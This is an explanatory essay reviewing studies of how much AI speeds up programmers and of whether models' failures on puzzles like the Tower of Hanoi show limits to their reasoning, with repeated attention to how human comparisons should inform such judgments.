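METR is now considering several other designs, including shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks that developers can't choose, and assigning each developer, instead of each task, to a condition with or without AI. The last design would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but would make it even harder to recruit anyone who dislikes working without AI.

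### Counting the work at one company

Other researchers have avoided both problems by using records of work that developers did anyway. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before accepting.

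The average active developer at the company studied made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Not all of this increase was due to AI, since other things at the company changed too. He et al. therefore compared each developer's output before and after the developer began using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI increased output by 46% at the level of use reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither of them statistically reliable. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

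Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Pull requests are also a rough measure of work, especially once management has set a target for them. The researchers checked whether developers had merely split their work into smaller pull requests, but the typical pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines.

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but the reversal rate wouldn't reveal code that works but will be hard to maintain.

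He and colleagues also describe a study of 16,223 engineers at Microsoft, who made roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Part of that difference could be because engineers use AI more when they have a lot to do.

These results conflict less with METR's first trial than they seem to. In codebases that the company had started since 2022, AI raised output by 44%. In older ones, the increase was 12%, which could have been due to chance. METR's developers worked on projects that were ten years old on average, and they used earlier AI models.

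### What surveys of AI users can show

METR's first trial is evidence that AI slowed the participating developers down in early 2025, and that their own reports were a poor guide to how it affected their work.

The first claim, that AI slowed programmers by 19%, is out of date as an estimate of AI's effect on programming. It came from 16 people working on one kind of project with the tools available over a few months. Evidence since then points towards a speed-up, though nobody has measured it cleanly.

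The second claim was better supported from the start. The interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true figure might have been close to zero. Even then, developers who believed they had saved 20% would have been wrong by more than 20 percentage points. The claim also doesn't depend much on the quality of the tools, because a developer in 2026 still can't see how long her task would have taken without AI.

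The size and direction of the error could well have changed, though. If AI now saves these developers 20% of their time, those who still report a 20% saving are right. But they reported much the same saving when AI was slowing them down, so a correct report now would not show that they can perceive the effect. To test that, researchers would need to check whether reports rise and fall with the measured effect across developers or tools. The 2025 trial could not settle this with 16 developers and one average, and METR's second experiment has no reliable measurement to compare the reports with.

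If most programmers in a survey say that AI saves them a day a week, that is weak evidence that it does and better evidence that they like using it. Some of METR's developers turned down paid work to avoid giving up AI, which also suggests that they like using it, although they may value the reduced effort more than any time saved. Surveys can also show how many people use AI and what they use it for, since users can remember this.

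Comparing answers to the same survey across years is a little more reliable. If people overstated the benefit by the same amount each time, the measured increase would still be accurate. But newer models write more fluently and take over more of the effort, and either change could inflate people's estimates without saving them any time.

Individual reports also leave out extra work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a 2025 survey in which most developers felt that AI had boosted their work, while records of the same developers' projects showed that time spent on review rose steeply. Both can be accurate, because the person who writes the code notices that it went quickly but may not notice the time a colleague spends checking it.

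METR still expects that careful questionnaires, combined with studies of how people spend their time, could produce useful evidence. Its first trial suggests asking developers how long a particular task took, soon after they finish it. Developers in the trial gave usable answers to that question, but they were wrong about how much AI had helped them overall.

The same caution applies to people who report that AI is no use to them. A developer who tried it for a week and felt slower may be right, but she hasn't seen the same tasks done with and without it either.

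## Judging what AI cannot do without testing people

People have long misjudged which of their own abilities would be hard to build into a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had already suggested why this surprises people when he wrote that "in general, we're least aware of what our minds do best."

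Someone who multiplies 47 by 86 in her head notices each step and finds it tiring. When she recognises a friend across the street, she notices no steps. If she judges a task's complexity by how much work she notices, she will expect face recognition to be easier to program. Evolution refined perception and movement over millions of years, while arithmetic is recent, which may be why effortless skills can be so complicated. But Minsky's point is enough to explain why people underestimate that complexity.

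People can also misjudge tasks that feel like work. They may know a method, assume they could follow it as long as necessary, and conclude that a machine that goes wrong halfway lacks an ability they have. In 2025, researchers argued over whether something like this had happened with a children's puzzle.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose size they could vary. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of discs on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

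To move the largest disc, the solver must first move all the others to the spare peg, and afterwards move them all again to put them back on top. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n discs, then:

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

One disc takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7 and four take 15. In general, n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight discs and 1,023 for ten.

The models had to write out every move in a single reply, without running any code, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Each model made 25 attempts at each size. Claude solved the puzzle with five discs almost every time, but the reasoning models' accuracy fell sharply at seven or eight discs and soon reached zero. In another puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless her own agent is there too. The table shows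 where the first mistake typically came.

| Puzzle | Moves needed | First mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 discs | 255 | Around move 50 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 10 discs | 1,023 | Around move 100 |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 11 | As early as move 4 |

As the puzzles grew, the models wrote longer chains of thought, but near the point of failure the chains became shorter again, although the models had room to write much more. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

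### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

Critics responded within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Claude Opus mostly wrote, argued that the failures came from the design of the test. One objection was that the models had reached their output limit, or had stopped early to avoid reaching it. A model solving the Tower of Hanoi for another user had written that the pattern continued but that it would stop there to keep the answer short.

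Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten pieces of text, and most of the models could write 64,000. At that rate, they could fit the full list of moves for 12 discs, about 41,000 pieces, but not the list for 13. But eight discs need only about 2,550, so the limit can't explain why the models failed there. Lawsen suggests that they misjudged how much they could write, which is possible, since models often predict their own success badly. That might explain a list that breaks off, but not an illegal move at around move 50.

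Lawsen's second objection was that the researchers had marked the models wrong for failing some River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, nobody can get everyone across. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these puzzles. They reply that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where a solution exists.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for a reliable result. The programs show that the models knew the method, but not that they had worked it out themselves, because such programs are common online. They also don't show that the models could follow the method for hundreds of steps, which is what Shojaee and colleagues had set out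 to test.

### How small slips add up

*Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* criticises the Apple researchers for overlooking mundane explanations. An obvious one is that long answers give more chances to slip. If someone gets each move right with probability p, and never goes back to correct a mistake, her chance of getting all m moves right is:

P(all right) = pᵐ

| Moves right, on average | 5 discs | 8 discs | 10 discs |
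| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |

A solver who makes one mistake in a hundred moves would therefore seem to lose her ability to solve the puzzle between five and eight discs, although her reasoning had not changed.

But occasional slips probably aren't the whole explanation. A model that slipped about once in 50 moves would solve the five-disc puzzle only about half the time. Claude solved it almost every time, so its error rate per move must have been higher in the larger puzzles. Claude also made its first mistake earlier with 12 discs than with ten, which a constant error rate would not predict. Shojaee and colleagues regard this as a sign that the models apply the method inconsistently. People might also make more slips per move with more discs, since they would have more positions to track, but someone would have to test them to find out.

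### What people would score

Shojaee and colleagues compared models with people only on a mathematics competition, and gave no human scores for the puzzles. People did better on the 2025 exams than on the 2024 ones, but the models did worse. The researchers took this as a possible sign that the models had seen the older questions in training, an explanation they could hardly have considered without the human results.

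Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who welcomed the Apple results, concedes in Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* that many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. In O'Reilly's *Hanoi Turned Upside Down*, a commentator who knows the method expects he would get lost somewhere in the 32,767 moves needed for 15 discs. Both claims are guesses, though probably correct.

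Psychologists have used the Tower of Hanoi for decades, but usually with far fewer than eight discs. The 26 students in *Different delayed consequences of attaining a plateau phase* practised with four discs on a screen. In *Influence of allelic variations in relation to norepinephrine and mineralocorticoid receptors*, a study of psychopathic traits, people had five minutes to work up from three discs to five. People in these experiments can usually see where the discs are after every move, and an illegal move doesn't necessarily end the attempt. No published experiment seems to have required people to write out all 255 moves for eight discs without seeing any discs, and counted one mistake as failure.

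The result of such an experiment is hard to predict. A person can't hold the positions of eight discs in working memory, but she could redraw them on paper after each move, much as a model can reread what it has written. There is also a shortcut. Every other move shifts the smallest disc to the next peg, always in the same direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that leaves that disc in place. A patient person who knew this might well finish, but someone who had just learned the rules probably wouldn't, and few people would conclude from her failure that she couldn't reason.

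### What the puzzles show without a human score

Shojaee and colleagues can defend much of their result without testing people, because they mainly compared how the same models did on different puzzles. If a model can make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but goes wrong by the fourth move of a River Crossing puzzle that needs only 11, its ability is uneven, whatever people can do. The researchers suspect that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles for models to learn from. If that explains the failure, a model's success at one puzzle is a poor guide to how it will do at a less familiar one.

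Their finding that instructions didn't help is weaker evidence. A model that already knew the method for the Tower of Hanoi had little to gain from reading it. They therefore repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and the instructions again made little difference. But the method they supplied for that puzzle was to try possible moves and go back whenever none worked. Following it still requires a search, which is much more work than copying out known steps.

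They also defend the ban on programs by comparing it to a teacher asking students to solve an integral by hand, even though software could do it, because she wants to see what they understand. The comparison is fair, but the teacher knows roughly what students who understand integration can do by hand. If everyone made a mistake on a problem with a thousand steps, she would conclude that the problem was a bad test of understanding.

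The conclusion about reasoning therefore needs a human comparison more than the rest of the study does. People who conclude that a model doesn't really reason because it fails at eight discs are assuming that anything that reasons would succeed. If most people fail too, that assumption is false, and the models may have failed for the same reasons as people.

Later tests support the claim that the models really struggled with the puzzle. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) criticises the impossible River Crossing puzzles, but reports that models still went wrong at about eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models also had to write out whole solutions, and no output limit cut off any of their answers. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language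 Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine kinds of puzzle. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are old models, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

### Tests that measured people

Some researchers test people before they draw conclusions about AI. In the ARC-AGI-2 test, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tried the tasks on people and kept the tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

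This guarantees that the tasks are possible, which the Apple researchers had not checked for River Crossing. It doesn't mean that a typical person would solve them all. Suppose ten people each solve a random 60% of the tasks. More than 99% of the tasks will then have been solved by at least two of them. A model that scored 70% would do worse than the group combined but better than any person in it.

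ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small interactive games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. The foundation later reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

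The human results made the score of 0.5% informative because they showed that the games were not too hard for everyone. They could not show how long the gap would last, and anyone who called it a fundamental limit in March would have had to reconsider within six months.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day, when the foundation ran it with different software that included OpenAI-designed features for managing the text the model works from. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models. It is less clear which figure is fairer for comparing the model with people, since a person needs no extra software to remember what she tried a few minutes ago. Testing people therefore doesn't settle what a model can do, because someone still has to decide what help each side may have.

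### Passing a test made for people

An untested assumption about people can also make a model look better than it is. A student who correctly defines a haiku can usually recognise one, so a teacher rarely needs to test both. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and also write haiku with the wrong syllable count, so one question is enough to reveal the mistake.

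"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls a set of questions a keystone if only a person who understands the concept being tested could answer all of them correctly. A keystone is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. If a model can answer the keystone questions and still misuse the concept, it has Potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages of Russian legend. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it and then correctly judged that its lines didn't rhyme.

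Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, it still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met given conditions, and 40% of the time to edit an example correctly. On questions about whether something was an example of the concept, the reported failure rate was 55%, but that figure is scaled so that guessing would score 100%:

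Reported rate = share of wrong answers ÷ 0.5

The models were therefore wrong on a little over a quarter of these questions, compared with half for someone who guessed.

Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether people might fail these tasks too, but they reported no human scores. Instead, they gave examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. This is convincing for rhymes but less convincing for the psychological biases, where models judged posts from an online forum and experts in behavioural science decided the right answers. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy, which is persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it, might still disagree with an expert about whether a stranger's post is an example. Students also memorise definitions without being able to use them. The researchers partly allowed for this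 by also requiring a model to classify several examples correctly before they credited it with understanding. Its later answers were then only modestly better.

Newer models still apply concepts unevenly. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something that met a condition and then judge whether it did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when giving one valid example of a concept, but 0.60 when listing several. Consistency doesn't guarantee understanding, however, because a model can consistently apply a wrong idea, such as a mistaken view of which symptoms are urgent. In a set of medical cases, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had identified.

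Exam results are still useful. A model that does well on a set of law-school questions will probably do well on similar ones. But a person's high score is also evidence of abilities the exam didn't test, and a model needs separate tests for those.

### Two kinds of bias

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe two mistakes. Anthropomorphic bias is attributing human abilities to a model without good evidence, for example by assuming that it understands rhyme because it can define the word. Anthropocentric bias is holding a model to human standards without good reason, and refusing to credit it with an ability that works differently from ours. They think some researchers have fallen into the second while trying to avoid the first.

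Millière and Rathkopf distinguish competence, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, how well it does on a particular occasion. Psychologists use this distinction to explain both why a student who cheats may pass without knowing the subject and why a nervous student may fail despite knowing it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily explain away language models' successes but seldom their failures.

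One example involves sentences with clauses nested inside one another, in which a verb has to agree with a distant noun. In an experiment by Lakretz and colleagues, people did better than language models. But the people had easier conditions, because they had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been tested on.

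This kind of explanation can become an excuse, since a defender can blame almost any failure on the test conditions. Lampinen's version is persuasive because he changed the conditions and the models then succeeded. For the Tower of Hanoi, nobody has shown that a longer output limit would prevent the mistakes at eight discs.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a model's method just because people use a different one. As far as researchers could tell, Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't carry the 1 when it added 36 and 59, but that is no reason to deny that it can add. The test is whether its method works for sums it hasn't seen before.

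The bias most relevant to the puzzles is judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of what people can do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). A critic might, for example, expect a model to be almost perfect at grammar while excusing people's slips as tiredness or distraction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly counts holding a model to standards that people would not meet either as one way of underrating it.

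### Demanding more of a machine

There can still be good reasons to set such standards. Marcus accepts that people have many of the limits the Apple researchers found in models, but points out that we built calculators and computers to do long, tedious work reliably. He doesn't want an AI system that forgets to carry the 1 just because people sometimes do, and he doubts that an unreliable system could be safe.

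Marcus's argument is a good one about what a machine should be able to do before we depend on it, but it isn't evidence about whether the machine reasons. A calculator meets his standard for arithmetic without reasoning, and a person who reasons well may not meet it. His argument also weakens the case for barring models from writing programs. If we want a correct list of 32,767 moves, writing and running a short program meets that need and is a better method than having the model list the moves itself.

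How reliable a machine needs to be depends on the task and on what would happen without it. If a hospital wants software to calculate doses, and a nurse now does this with a calculator and has a colleague check her result, the hospital needs to know how often the two of them get a dose wrong. It has no reason to compare the software with a nurse doing sums in her head.
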